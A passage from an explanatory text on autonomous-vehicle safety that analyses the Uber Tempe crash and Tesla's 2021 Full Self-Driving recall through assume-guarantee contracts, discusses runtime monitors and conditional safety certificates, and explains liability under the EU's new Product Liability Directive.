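That worry explains the entry at 1.2 seconds. Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or increasing the deceleration faster than 5 m/s³. It then suppressed braking for one second, to allow time for the software to check whether the danger was real or for the operator to take over. It did not alert the operator when this second began. If braking within the limits could still prevent the collision after that second, the software braked. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually, rather than braking as hard as it could to soften the impact.

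The delay was not the only problem. When it began, the car was travelling at 19.3 m/s and had about 22 m left. Had the software started braking at once, but built up its braking at only 5 m/s³, the car would still have hit Herzberg at roughly 15.5 m/s instead of 17.4 m/s. After the crash Uber raised this limit to 20 m/s³, which would have reduced the impact speed to about 10.4 m/s. (This calculation ignores the short distance that Herzberg would have walked in the extra time.)

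Uber also removed the delay and made the software remember an object's earlier positions when its label changed and allow for pedestrians who cross anywhere. Based on its own simulation, Uber told the investigators that the new software would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact (Fortune, 2019). The company saw no increase in false alarms after removing the delay, but by then it was testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph.

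### Volvo's disabled brakes

The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, called City Safety, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. It worked when a person drove the car, but switched off whenever Uber's software took control. Both companies told the NTSB that this was because their radars used the same frequencies and might misread each other's signals, and because the car's brake module had no rule for choosing between two braking commands.

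These are assumptions that two components make about each other. The companies had identified them but resolved the conflict by removing one of the components. Uber's software took over collision avoidance from Volvo's system but guaranteed less, because it did not brake hard merely to reduce an impact. In the terms used above, the replacement did not refine the original. After the crash, Uber moved its radars to another frequency and worked out with Volvo which command should take priority, so both systems could run together.

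Volvo simulated what City Safety would have done, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, and the brakes would have engaged 1.4 seconds before impact. In 17 variations the car missed her, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph.

The simulations have several limits:

- They assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.
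- Herzberg walked in a straight line at constant speed. The car missed her because braking gave her time to get clear, so the result might differ if she had hesitated. In the video she looks towards the car about a second before impact.
- Volvo specified the pedestrian function for speeds up to 43 mph, and the car was travelling slightly faster.
- According to the same specification, the system could reduce the car's speed by up to 28 mph for a pedestrian. That would leave about 15 mph, which is hard to reconcile with impacts below 10 mph.

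Volvo also had an interest in the result, but Thatcham Research, a British organisation, repeated the scenario on a test track with a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. City Safety would probably have made the crash less severe, but the figure of 17 out of 20 is not the probability that Herzberg would have lived.

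### The operator as a component

Volvo's system was off and Uber's own braking was limited, so Uber relied on the operator in an emergency. Its rules required her to watch the road, keep her hands near the wheel and a foot near the brake, and intervene when necessary. Investigators estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding in time to prevent the crash.

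The operator was streaming a television programme on her phone. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone. She looked down again about six seconds before impact and looked up with one second left. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its records show that she hadn't touched it.

Uber had evidence that this assumption could fail. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones. It retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. A camera recorded the operator in every car, but supervisors seldom watched the videos. Uber could have used the cameras to check on operators during drives. After the crash, it installed a system that sounds a chime and notifies a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds.

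About five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the crew from two people to one so that it could run more cars. The second person had recorded unusual events on a laptop, and Uber thought a simpler tablet made that job unnecessary. But the second person could also spot hazards and remind the driver to watch the road. Other companies, such as General Motors' subsidiary Cruise, used two people, according to Fortune. Streetsblog USA reports that Uber later acknowledged it had underestimated how hard the operators' task was.

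Unlike a brake or a sensor, a human supervisor becomes less attentive the less often the machine fails, which psychologists call automation complacency. The operator had completed this route 73 times under computer control, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. Improving the software therefore made the assumption about the operator less likely to hold. The contracts described earlier treat an assumption as fixed, so an integrator would have to measure the operator's attention again after every software improvement.

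The software also relied on the operator to handle emergencies while the operator relied on the software to drive. This circular dependence resembles the two empty guarantees of cruise control and lane keeping. An early alarm might have broken it, but the alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to respond.

| Guarantee | Assumption it relied on | Who could have known it might be false | Who could have checked it while driving |
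|---|---|---|---|
| The software predicts where an object will go | The object keeps its label, and pedestrians use crosswalks | Uber, which trained its operators to expect jaywalkers | Uber's software, by counting changes of label |
| The software brakes in time to avoid a collision | It recognises the danger while gentle enough braking still suffices | Uber | Uber's software, which found out 1.2 seconds before impact |
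| The car and its operator together avoid whatever the software misses | The operator is watching and will brake | Uber, which had caught 18 operators using phones | Uber, with the camera inside the car |
| Volvo's system brakes for pedestrians | No other system uses its radar frequencies or sends braking commands | Volvo and Uber, which both knew | Nobody needed to, since the conflict was permanent |

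All of these assumptions were false in Tempe. The last one did no harm by itself, but it led to the decision to switch off Volvo's system.

### Who answered for the Tempe crash

Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks and did not disclose the terms. In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. A grand jury charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in 2023, and the court sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

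The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also cited Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to guard against their complacency, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It added that Herzberg had crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and that Arizona's transport department had not supervised the tests sufficiently. Of the parties the board criticised, only the operator was convicted in the criminal case.

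### Whether contracts would have prevented the crashes

The crashes can also be read as failures of design and supervision that no contract between components would have prevented. This reading has considerable merit. Tesla had already written down where drivers should use Autopilot, and Uber had banned phones, so neither crash happened because a condition went unstated. Uber's confusion about labels arose within a single company. The Delray Beach crash suggests that a clearer agreement between Tesla and Mobileye would not have been enough, because a Tesla still struck a crossing truck after Mobileye had stopped supplying the company. Hart called Williston an example of introducing automation "because we can", without adequate thought for the people who use it.

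The argument for contracts is that they require a company to show that each assumption holds. Tesla would have had to show that cars stayed off roads with crossing traffic, which a line in the manual does not establish. Uber would have had to state that the operator replaced Volvo's emergency braking, and its own records contained reasons to doubt that she would always be watching. The NTSB, without using contracts, similarly recommended that manufacturers build in safeguards to restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for.

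A contract alone would probably have changed little, as the rival reading holds. Both companies could have written down the assumption that a human was paying attention, marked it as satisfied and carried on. A contract would have constrained them more if someone outside the company had to accept the evidence. Arizona had no process for approving tests with an operator on board when Uber was testing in Tempe, and no state official would have asked to see what Uber assumed about its operators.

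## A software update that changed what the network relied on

An assumption can hold when a car leaves the factory and fail later because something in the car or around it has changed. In October 2021 Tesla sent a software update to about 11,700 cars, and by the next morning some of them were braking unnecessarily.

### From a sleeping chip to false braking

The cars were Models S, X, 3 and Y whose owners had early access to the beta version of Full Self-Driving, Tesla's driver assistance software. Tesla described the defect in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), a form that manufacturers fill in when they recall vehicles. The fault developed in five steps:

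1. The update, firmware 2021.36.5.2, introduced a fault in the communication between two chips in the car.
2. The fault appeared when the car woke from Sentry Mode, in which a parked car watches its surroundings, or from Summon Standby Mode, in which it waits for its owner to call it by phone. One of the chips sleeps in these modes.
3. The neural networks that process video on that chip then ran less regularly than expected.
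4. When other vehicles were present, this could produce negative velocities for them.
5. The negative velocities could trigger the forward-collision warning or automatic emergency braking.

| Date in 2021 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Saturday 23 October, late | Tesla releases the update |
| Sunday 24 October | Owners report false warnings and braking. Within hours, Tesla cancels the update on cars that haven't installed it. On the others, it switches off both functions, restores earlier software, or does both. By evening it has found the cause and written a correction |
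| Monday 25 October | After testing overnight, Tesla sends out version 2021.36.5.3 and switches the functions back on |
| Tuesday 26 October | Tesla decides on a recall |
| Friday 29 October | Tesla reports 11,704 affected cars, of which all but 17 have the correction |
| 12 November | Every affected car has the correction |
| 22 December | Tesla amends the number of cars to 11,728 |

The amended report filed with NHTSA lists 39 customer reports that were or might be related to the problem, about one for every 300 cars. That isn't a failure rate, since many owners may not have driven that Sunday or may not have complained. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries. The Drive's *Tesla Recalls Nearly 12,000 Cars After Faulty FSD Beta Update* describes drivers whose cars kept braking even at a safe distance from the vehicle ahead.

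Tesla fixed the fault quickly, but it learned of the problem from its customers. By Sunday evening its engineers could reproduce the fault every time, so a test that woke the car from the relevant mode before driving would probably have caught it before release. The report doesn't explain why Tesla's own tests missed it.

Tesla was both developer and integrator here, so any contract would have been between groups of engineers in one company.

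### The assumption as a timing condition

Tesla's report also doesn't explain how irregular running turned into negative velocities. The following calculation shows one way it could happen, with illustrative figures. Suppose the software estimates the velocity of a vehicle ahead from its distance in two successive images, d₁ and d₂:

velocity = own speed + (d₂ − d₁)/50 ms.

The car is travelling at 20 m/s, 30 m behind a vehicle travelling at 15 m/s. In 50 ms the gap shrinks by 0.25 m, so the formula correctly gives the other vehicle's speed as 20 − 5 = 15 m/s. If the network misses four images, 250 ms pass and the gap shrinks by 1.25 m. The software still divides by 50 ms and gets 20 − 25 = −5 m/s. The vehicle ahead then seems to be reversing towards the car, with a collision about 1.2 seconds away instead of 6.

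The violated assumption is that the images are evenly spaced. If c_k is the time at which the camera took the k-th image that the network processes, a monitor can check

|c_{k+1} − c_k − 50 ms| ≤ 10 ms.

This limits the error in the closing speed to 20 per cent. The condition needs a lower limit as well as an upper one, because images only 25 ms apart would halve the estimated closing speed and the car might brake too late.

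The monitor must also raise an alarm if 60 ms pass without a new image. In the example, it would react about 190 ms before the late image arrived, and the software could discard the wrong velocity instead of braking for it. The monitor should run on the other chip so that it also detects a failed connection between the chips.

The integrator could also make a car that has just woken up wait for 40 regular images, which take two seconds, before enabling emergency braking. The delay hardly matters while the car is parked.

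A better solution might be to remove the assumption. An ordinary program could easily do this by dividing by the measured 250 ms, which would give 15 m/s again. But a network that has learned to judge motion from evenly spaced images would need training on unevenly spaced ones, and its developer would need new evidence that it works on them.

### Five kinds of change after release

An update to the surrounding software is only one way in which an assumption can become false:

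| Change | Example | Who usually learns of it first | What to redo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update to surrounding software | Images reach the network unevenly | Integrator, which writes or approves the update | Integrator's evidence for every assumption the update can affect |
| Worn or replaced hardware | Weak brakes, or a camera that tilts after a windscreen repair | Workshop or owner | Measurements on that car; the network's proof stands |
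| New environment | Night driving, or a country with different roads | Driver, or the integrator if it collects data from its cars | Integrator's evidence about conditions, and tests of the network in them |
| Retrained network | New weights in the network file | Developer | The network's proof; the proof for the vehicle stands if the new network meets the old contract |
| Changed user | A new owner, or one who has stopped watching the road | Possibly nobody; the integrator if the car records attention | Evidence about how people use the system |

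The integrator learns of a software update before it reaches the road, so it has time to check it. It can allow for wear by assuming in its proof the weakest brakes that a workshop would still pass, instead of new ones. Repairs are harder to plan for, because the camera in the earlier example could tilt by only 0.04 degrees before the distance was wrong by 1 m, and the workshop that replaces the windscreen may never have seen the contract.

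Nobody announces a change of environment, and it is hard to recognise if the original conditions weren't written down. In *Setting AI in Context*, Heyn, Subbiah and colleagues found that an automotive supplier lacked documentation of assumptions about the operating context, and that the people who developed the functions were too little involved in defining that context. Fraunhofer IESE's *ODD Change Management* reports that there are no established methods for documenting operational design domains in a way that suits safety engineering. An integrator that wants to sell its car in another country may therefore have no list of the original conditions to compare with the new roads.

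A retrained network can also make the monitors around it less effective. If engineers tuned a monitor to catch the old network's typical mistakes, the new network may make fewer mistakes but of a kind that the monitor misses. The developer's new proof does not cover this, so the integrator has to test the monitor again.

### Finding the evidence that an update affects

Contracts reduce the work after a change only if the integrator knows which assumptions the change can affect. For the 2021 update, the check would ideally have gone like this:

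1. The engineers list what they changed, here the communication between the chips.
2. They look up every assumption whose evidence depends on that part, including the one about evenly spaced images.
3. They repeat the timing test in every mode from which the car can start a drive.
4. If the test passes, the rest of the safety argument stands. If it fails, they either correct the update or verify the network under a weaker assumption.

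The third step takes little work compared with verifying a network. People are more likely to make mistakes in the second, because someone has to know that a parking feature can affect how the car judges the speed of other traffic. Software that shares a processor with the network can also delay it, even if the two exchange no data.

The fingerprint that Daggitt and colleagues store with a proof would not have helped. It detects changes to the network file, but a fault like this one can occur while the file is unchanged.

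Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, recommend treating contracts as versioned documents that change along with the model, its training data and its operational domain. A contract's assumptions can include limits on delay. If an assumption fails during operation, the component should report its output as unknown or degraded. Tesla's cars would then have passed on "velocity unknown" instead of a negative number. The paper is a research agenda and reports no test of this approach in a car.

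### What UN Regulation 156 requires

UN Regulation 156 governs software updates in the countries that apply it, including Japan and the members of the European Union. The United States, where Tesla's recall took place, does not apply it. The regulation came into force in January 2021, and the EU has required it for all new cars since July 2024.

The manufacturer needs a certificate for its software update management system, meaning the procedures by which it prepares and distributes updates. The certificate lasts for at most three years. Among other things, the procedures have to let the manufacturer:

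- identify which other systems depend on the one it is updating;
- identify the vehicles concerned and confirm that the update is compatible with their configuration;
- assess and record whether the update affects a system that the authorities have approved, or any other system that the vehicle needs to operate safely;
- keep track of which software version each approved system contains.

If an update changes something that was part of the approval, the manufacturer has to go back to the approval authority. For over-the-air updates, the vehicle must have enough power to finish the installation. If the installation fails, the vehicle has to return to the earlier version or enter a safe state. The manufacturer also has to tell the owner what the update changes.

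The duty to identify dependent systems is close to the second step of the check above. But the regulation prescribes a procedure and leaves the technical tests to the manufacturer, which could follow the procedure faithfully and still overlook the link between Sentry Mode and emergency braking. The rule about failed installations would not have applied to a fault like Tesla's either, since the update installed correctly and then misbehaved. (Who pays when an update causes harm is treated below.)

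### Combining what several monitors report

A monitor can check the spacing of images exactly, but most assumptions are harder to observe, and for those it can at best estimate the probability that they hold. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) presents a way to combine several such estimates into a single measure of confidence that a safety proof currently applies. These monitors check the proof's assumptions, whereas the highway shield checks the network's actions and the TaxiNet monitor checks its estimates.

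To apply the method, engineers first verify the system and write a logical formula for which combination of assumptions is enough for safety. They then build a monitor for each assumption and calibrate it so that, for example, the assumption holds in about 80 per cent of the cases where the monitor outputs 0.8. Finally, they combine the monitors' outputs according to the formula.

Suppose a car is safe if its images are evenly spaced and at least one of its two distance sensors, a camera and a laser, is accurate. The monitors report a confidence of 0.95 in the image spacing, 0.9 in the camera and 0.8 in the laser. If the three conditions are independent, the probability that at least one sensor is accurate is 0.9 + 0.8 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.98, and the confidence in the whole proof is 0.95 × 0.98, or about 0.93. The integrator chooses a threshold below which the car switches to a fallback.

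Ruchkin and colleagues tested the method on two simulated systems with neural network controllers, a mountain car and an underwater vehicle. In the mountain car, a textbook exercise, a weak car has to gather speed to climb a hill. A run counted as safe if the car reached the top within 110 steps. The underwater vehicle had to stay between 10 and 50 m from a pipeline. In each system, one monitor checked position (and, in the mountain car, sensor noise), and another checked whether the system moved as the equations predicted. In a third of the underwater runs, a fin could get stuck, which would violate the assumption that the vehicle moved as predicted.

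There were 2,002 runs of the car and 194 of the underwater vehicle. The ranking score in the table is the probability that a monitor gives a higher confidence to a safe moment than to an unsafe one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing:

| | Mountain car | Underwater vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking score, first monitor alone | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Ranking score, second monitor alone | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Ranking score, product of both | 0.78 | 0.82 |
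| Average calibration error of the product | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Worst overconfidence, ordinary calibration | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Worst overconfidence, cautious calibration | 0.18 | −0.08 |

Multiplying the two outputs predicted safety better than either monitor alone, though the gain was small for the underwater vehicle. The last two lines compare the reported confidence with how often the system stayed safe, at the confidence level where the monitor overestimated safety most. Ruchkin and colleagues tried to remove this overconfidence by penalising it more heavily during calibration. This worked for the underwater vehicle, where the reported confidence stayed below the true rate of safety. It did not help for the mountain car, because the second monitor's estimates became less cautious when it reported 0.9 or more, the readings a car would rely on to keep driving. Ruchkin and colleagues therefore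 suggest using such confidence as an early warning and not as the final decision on safety.

They also prove limits on the calibration error, but these are loose. With the errors measured for the mountain car's two monitors, the theorem allows the product to be off by more than 0.53 on average when estimating whether both assumptions hold, while the measured error was 0.09. The theorems cover only two assumptions, and a vehicle has many more. Ten monitors that each report 0.95 give a product of 0.60, so a car with a strict threshold would rarely be allowed to drive itself.

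If two assumptions tend to fail together, the probability that both hold is higher than the product of their separate probabilities, so the product is a cautious estimate. A cause that misleads two monitors at once is more dangerous than this dependence. For example, a wrong clock could make both the images and the distance readings look fine.

### Monitors that learn from simulated drives

A learned monitor predicts directly from the car's observations whether the car is about to leave its operational design domain, without needing a list of assumptions. In this approach, the domain is the set of situations from which the car stays safe for a fixed time, whatever happens next. In the bachelor's thesis *Learning Predictive Monitors for Autonomous Vehicles Using Binary Decision Trees*, Cluitmans (2025) adapted an existing framework to simulations in which a moving car must not hit a parked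 one.

The learning program runs many simulated drives and keeps only the data that a real car could observe. It then trains a decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no questions about those data, to predict whether a collision will follow. With the tree installed, the car drives again and brakes whenever the tree predicts a collision. The program then retrains the tree on the results of further simulated drives.

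Very few collisions remained in simple scenarios. In more complex ones, the trees fitted the training drives too closely and raised alarms far more often than collisions occurred. A monitor that always raises an alarm prevents every collision, so Cluitmans measured the share of drives with an alarm as well as the share with a collision.

Luque-Cerpa, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Contextual Runtime Monitors for Safe AI-Based Autonomy*, give the monitor more choices than carrying on or braking. Their car has several neural controllers, perhaps one that works well in rain and another at night. The monitor picks the one least likely to violate the safety requirement in the current conditions. If it rates none of them safe enough, it switches to a slower controller that engineers have verified.

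To learn which controller to use in which conditions, the program repeatedly selects a set of conditions and a controller, simulates a drive and records whether the car broke the requirement. It uses these records to estimate how likely each controller is to break the requirement in each set of conditions. The method limits regret, the largest difference in any conditions between the chosen controller's probability of breaking the requirement and that of the best choice. If the chosen controller fails in 5 per cent of rainy drives and the best one in 2 per cent, the regret is at least 3 percentage points. Luque-Cerpa and colleagues report that in two simulated driving scenarios the method was markedly safer and performed better than methods that ignored the conditions.

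This monitor checks only present conditions. If those are the weather, the traffic and the time of day, it can't detect that the car left Sentry Mode a minute ago. Somebody would have to add the last parking mode to the conditions, and anyone who had thought of that would already have tested for the fault. The estimates are also specific to each controller, so the developer has to collect new ones whenever it retrains a network.

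Many other monitors look for images that differ from the training data. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) argues from experiments that this is the wrong test. A monitor can be very good at recognising unfamiliar images and still give a false impression of safety, because networks also make mistakes on familiar images and can be right about unfamiliar ones. Measuring how many wrong predictions the monitor discards is more useful. In the timing example above, a monitor that looks for unfamiliar images would miss the change, since each image is ordinary and only the time between images is different.

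### Safety certificates that the car evaluates

In the early 2010s, Daniel Schneider and Mario Trapp proposed conditional safety certificates for systems whose components change or connect for the first time during operation. Engineers write a component's certificate before release. It contains several guarantees, each with a condition that combines guarantees from other components with evidence collected at runtime. The running system checks the conditions and relies on the strongest guarantee whose condition is true.

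A certificate for the network that brakes at 43 m could contain these levels, which use the figures from earlier examples:

| Level | Guarantee | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The car stops in time from up to 20 m/s | The brakes deliver 5 m/s², and the sensor, the delay and the spacing of images are within their limits |
| 2 | The car stops in time from up to 17.9 m/s | The brakes deliver only 4 m/s², and everything else is within its limits |
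| 3 | The car warns the driver that emergency braking is off | The warning light works |

When the brakes wear, the car drops to level 2 and limits its self-driving speed. When the images become irregular, it drops to level 3. The engineers have proved every level in advance, so the car's computer only has to check which conditions are true, which takes very little time. Šljivo and colleagues' weak contracts contain similar alternatives, but an engineer chooses between them once, when building the part into a vehicle.

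The certificate covers only the conditions that someone thought to list. If nobody at Tesla had listed evenly spaced images as a condition, a car with such a certificate would have stayed at level 1 while braking for no reason. And if the brakes' guarantee of 5 m/s² is a fixed entry from the factory, the certificate will still contain it when the brakes are worn out.

### Late warnings and unsafe fallbacks

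Even a correct warning can come too late. A car heading for a stationary obstacle at 20 m/s needs 40 m to stop if it brakes at 5 m/s², and 50 m at 4 m/s². At 20 m/s, it would cover those distances in 2 and 2.5 seconds. A monitor that learned to predict collisions 2.1 seconds ahead therefore warns just early enough with the stronger brakes. With the weaker ones, the car still hits the obstacle at 8 m/s (29 km/h), even if it brakes at once. Cluitmans points out that such a crash doesn't count as a missed alarm, since the monitor did raise one, and so includes it in the share of drives that end in a collision.

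Assumptions that the car can't observe directly take longer still to check. The monitor for the mountain car's equations of motion compared them with the last six observations. At 20 observations a second, collecting six takes 0.3 seconds, in which a car at 20 m/s covers 6 m. The 43-metre contract leaves only 3 m for sensor error and all delays together. Some assumptions, such as how hard the car in front could brake, may be impossible to measure until that car brakes hard.

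The fallback relies on assumptions too. When Tesla switched off emergency braking that Sunday, the false alarms stopped, but drivers also lost the function's protection in a real emergency. This was probably the right decision for a day or so, but it depended on drivers paying attention, the assumption that had failed in Williston.

Braking is the fallback in Cluitmans's simulations, where it is safe because no other car is moving. On a real road, braking can itself be dangerous, and the risk Tesla named in its report was a collision from behind. Suppose a car travelling at 20 m/s suddenly brakes at 5 m/s². A driver 15 m behind, at the same speed, takes one second to react and then brakes equally hard. The second car hits the first 3.5 seconds after the first starts braking, at a relative speed of 5 m/s (18 km/h). The first car would therefore have to check that nobody is following too closely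 before it brakes. If its rear camera images go through the same chip, the fault that calls for the fallback also removes the information the car needs to choose a safe one.

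## Who is liable when an assumption fails

A car drives at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. Its network should command full braking at 43 m but does so only at 10 m. The brakes also deliver only 4.9 m/s² instead of the promised 5. With an exact sensor and a delay of 0.1 s, the car hits the obstacle at 17.9 m/s and injures a passenger. Full-strength brakes would have lowered that speed by less than 0.1 m/s.

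Both suppliers broke their promises, but only the developer's breach made a noticeable difference. The passenger can still claim full damages from the vehicle maker, even though the maker may not have broken any promise. A contract can obscure the fact that who broke it, whose breach caused the harm and who has to pay are separate questions.

An assume-guarantee contract shows only who broke it. It is a specification, and it becomes legally binding only if the firms write it into a purchase agreement or a similar document. A development interface agreement mostly divides up the work, so it may not contain the guarantee. Even a legally binding assume-guarantee contract binds only the firms that signed it, not the passenger.

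### Software as a product

The main European rules are in *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, usually called the new Product Liability Directive. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 made this start date one day earlier than in the original text. A 1985 directive still governs products that were on the market before then, so most cars on the road will fall under the older rules for years.

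Liability under the new directive doesn't depend on fault. The injured person has to prove only that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. Software counts as a product. In the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, the European Union adds that this applies whether the software is stored on a device or runs in the cloud, and that the developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. A firm that sells a braking network to vehicle makers is therefore the manufacturer of a component. A digital service that the car needs for one of its functions, such as a continuous supply of traffic data, can also be a component.

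A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that a person is entitled to expect. The standard is what the public at large may expect, not what the buyer agreed to. Courts have to take into account, among other things:

- how people can reasonably be expected to use the product;
- the foreseeable effect of other products used together with it;
- whether a product whose purpose is to prevent damage failed to do so, which would apply to emergency braking.

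The test for a defect is different from the contract test, M ∩ A ⊆ G. A network can meet its contract in every run and still be defective because the contract's assumption excludes wet roads, which people drive on. Braking at 42.9 m may break the contract without making the network defective if the car has plenty of margin.

The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data. It does not cover the defective car itself or property used only for business, so a delivery firm whose van hits the obstacle can't use the directive to recover the cost of its van.

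### Claims against the vehicle maker and the developer

The vehicle maker is liable for a defective car, including any damage caused by a defective component that it built in or allowed someone else to build in. The component's manufacturer is also liable if the component's defect made the car defective. Their liability is joint and several, so the injured person can recover the whole sum from either. If the damages are €900,000 and the component's manufacturer is bankrupt, the vehicle maker pays the full €900,000. If the component's manufacturer is outside the EU, the firm that imported the component can be liable as well.

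The developer escapes liability if it proves that the car's defect is attributable to the car's design or to the vehicle maker's instructions. Suppose the safety manual requires brakes that deliver 5 m/s² and the vehicle maker fits brakes designed for 4. The developer can point to the manual, the brake specification and its own proof. If the vehicle maker asked for a lower threshold to avoid false alarms, the developer would have a defence based on those instructions.

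The developer must prove that this defence applies, and it covers only the developer's liability for the component. If the developer also designs the car's braking system or sells the car under its own name, the defence does not cover its liability in those roles.

If a defect and a third party's conduct both contribute to a crash, the manufacturer's liability to the injured person stays the same. Only the injured person's own fault can reduce it. A driver who ignored the road might therefore receive less for his own injuries, and Brown's family might have received less under such a rule. A pedestrian's claim would not be reduced because the car's operator was watching television, but it might be if the pedestrian had crossed carelessly.

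The directive doesn't cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside any commercial activity. A vehicle maker that builds such software into its cars is liable for its defects, but the volunteers who wrote it are not. openpilot is more complicated because owners install it themselves. A carmaker doesn't consent to an added component merely by leaving it technically possible to add one, so an injured person would have to claim against whoever supplied the software commercially. comma.ai sells the device, and a court might treat the software as part of that business. A volunteer who gives away a fork would probably be exempt. Where the directive applies, a no-warranty notice doesn't affect the injured person's claim.

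### Evidence that only the firms have

An injured passenger has no access to the network, its training data or the vehicle maker's brake tests. If the passenger's claim is plausible, a court can therefore order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. This can include documents that the defendant has to compile for the purpose. The court can also take steps to protect trade secrets.

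In some situations the court presumes part of the claimant's case, and the defendant then has to disprove it:

| What the claimant has shown | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose evidence as required | The product was defective |
| The product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use | The product was defective |
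| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or a causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The last row is likely to matter most for neural networks. The recitals list machine learning as a reason why proof may be too difficult, and the claimant can establish this difficulty without explaining how the network works. The recitals also treat a missing log as a breach of safety rules if the law required the product to keep one. This helps the claimant only with data that the law requires the product to log, which may not include the gap measured by a network.

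Contracts and proofs can help either side in a liability dispute. A list of inputs on which a network misbehaves, like the one from the highway study, would be damaging evidence against a developer that sold the network anyway. A developer that avoided running a verifier for fear of finding such inputs would still have a poor defence. A manufacturer can argue that nobody could have discovered the defect, but the test is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, regardless of what the firm knew. That argument is stronger for a large camera network, because no existing verifier can check one against the motion of a vehicle.

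### When an update creates the defect

A manufacturer normally escapes liability if it proves that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market. It can't use this defence if the defect comes from software or an update within its control, or from the lack of an update that the product needed to stay safe. A manufacturer keeps control as long as it can supply updates itself or through another firm.

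If an update like Tesla's of October 2021 caused an injury in a car covered by the directive, the manufacturer couldn't argue that the car had been safe when it left the factory. A court could consider the recall, but a recall alone does not create a presumption that the car was defective. The corrected version alone would not prove that the previous one was defective either, which protects firms that repair faults quickly.

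When the network developer and the vehicle maker are separate firms, liability depends largely on what changed. If the developer supplies a retrained network that brakes late and the vehicle maker approves it, the injured person can claim from both. If the vehicle maker changes other software so that images reach the network at uneven intervals, the vehicle maker is liable for the car, but the developer can argue that its unchanged network has no defect or that the fault lies in the car's design. That argument would be weaker if the developer knew that the network needed evenly spaced images and left this out of the manual.

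The law treats worn brakes differently from outdated software. A vehicle maker can still show that the brakes were sound when it sold the car and that wear made them dangerous later. However, the safety people may expect depends partly on how long a product should last. If the brakes can slow the car at only 4 m/s² after two years of normal driving, the weakness was probably already in the design.

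Claims normally expire ten years after the product went on the market. A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period. An update can count as one if it changes the car's performance in a way the original risk assessment didn't foresee and increases the risk. An update that lets a motorway system drive in cities might qualify, while a minor correction would not.

### Recovering the money from another firm

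Once a firm has compensated the injured person, it can seek contributions from the other liable firms under national law. An assume-guarantee contract is likely to have its greatest legal effect in these claims, which are called recourse claims. If the purchase agreement contains the assumption and the guarantee, the vehicle maker can show what the supplier promised, and the supplier can show the conditions attached to that promise.

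In the emergency-braking example, the vehicle maker would have a good case for recovering its losses from a sensor supplier that broke its guarantee, but it would have to bear the losses itself if it had misjudged how often customers drive in rain.

A firm may also agree to give up its right of recourse against another. The directive explicitly recognises such a waiver in favour of a small software supplier, broadly one with fewer than 50 employees and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million, counting any linked companies. The reasoning is that a start-up might otherwise be unable to bear the risk of supplying a carmaker, and that the carmaker is liable to the injured person in any case. Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, reported in June 2026 that the German and Slovak drafts omitted this rule. The German government thought it unnecessary because ordinary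 contract law already allowed such waivers.

None of these agreements can limit or exclude what the injured person may claim. Even a developer with a perfect waiver may have to pay the passenger first if the passenger sues it.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to have written agreements with their component suppliers, but this duty doesn't directly apply to AI in vehicles covered by the EU's type-approval rules. The European Commission must take some of the Act's technical requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules, but these don't include the requirement for written agreements.

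### Which countries have changed their law

Member states had until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, since it does not apply directly. In late summer 2026, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed three states that had done so (Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia) and twelve with drafts. The other twelve had published no draft, and five had made no known progress.

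Germany followed by publishing its new act on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), dated a week later, still lists only Hungary and Croatia as finished. It lists Lithuania as having only started, but Reed Smith gives the date and number of the Lithuanian act, so at least four countries appear to have finished.

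Other member states were late. Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026) reports that a Swedish parliamentary committee supported a bill on 19 November that would take effect on 1 January 2027. In Ireland, the responsible department said it would meet the deadline, but Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that no draft had appeared by 4 December.

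National laws also differ in ways that affect network developers. Finland doesn't let manufacturers defend themselves by arguing that nobody could have discovered the defect. The Finnish and Swedish proposals drop the word "excessive" from the rule on difficulties of proof, which may help claimants. Reed Smith doubts that the directive permits this omission, since the directive generally forbids national rules that are stricter or more lenient than its own.

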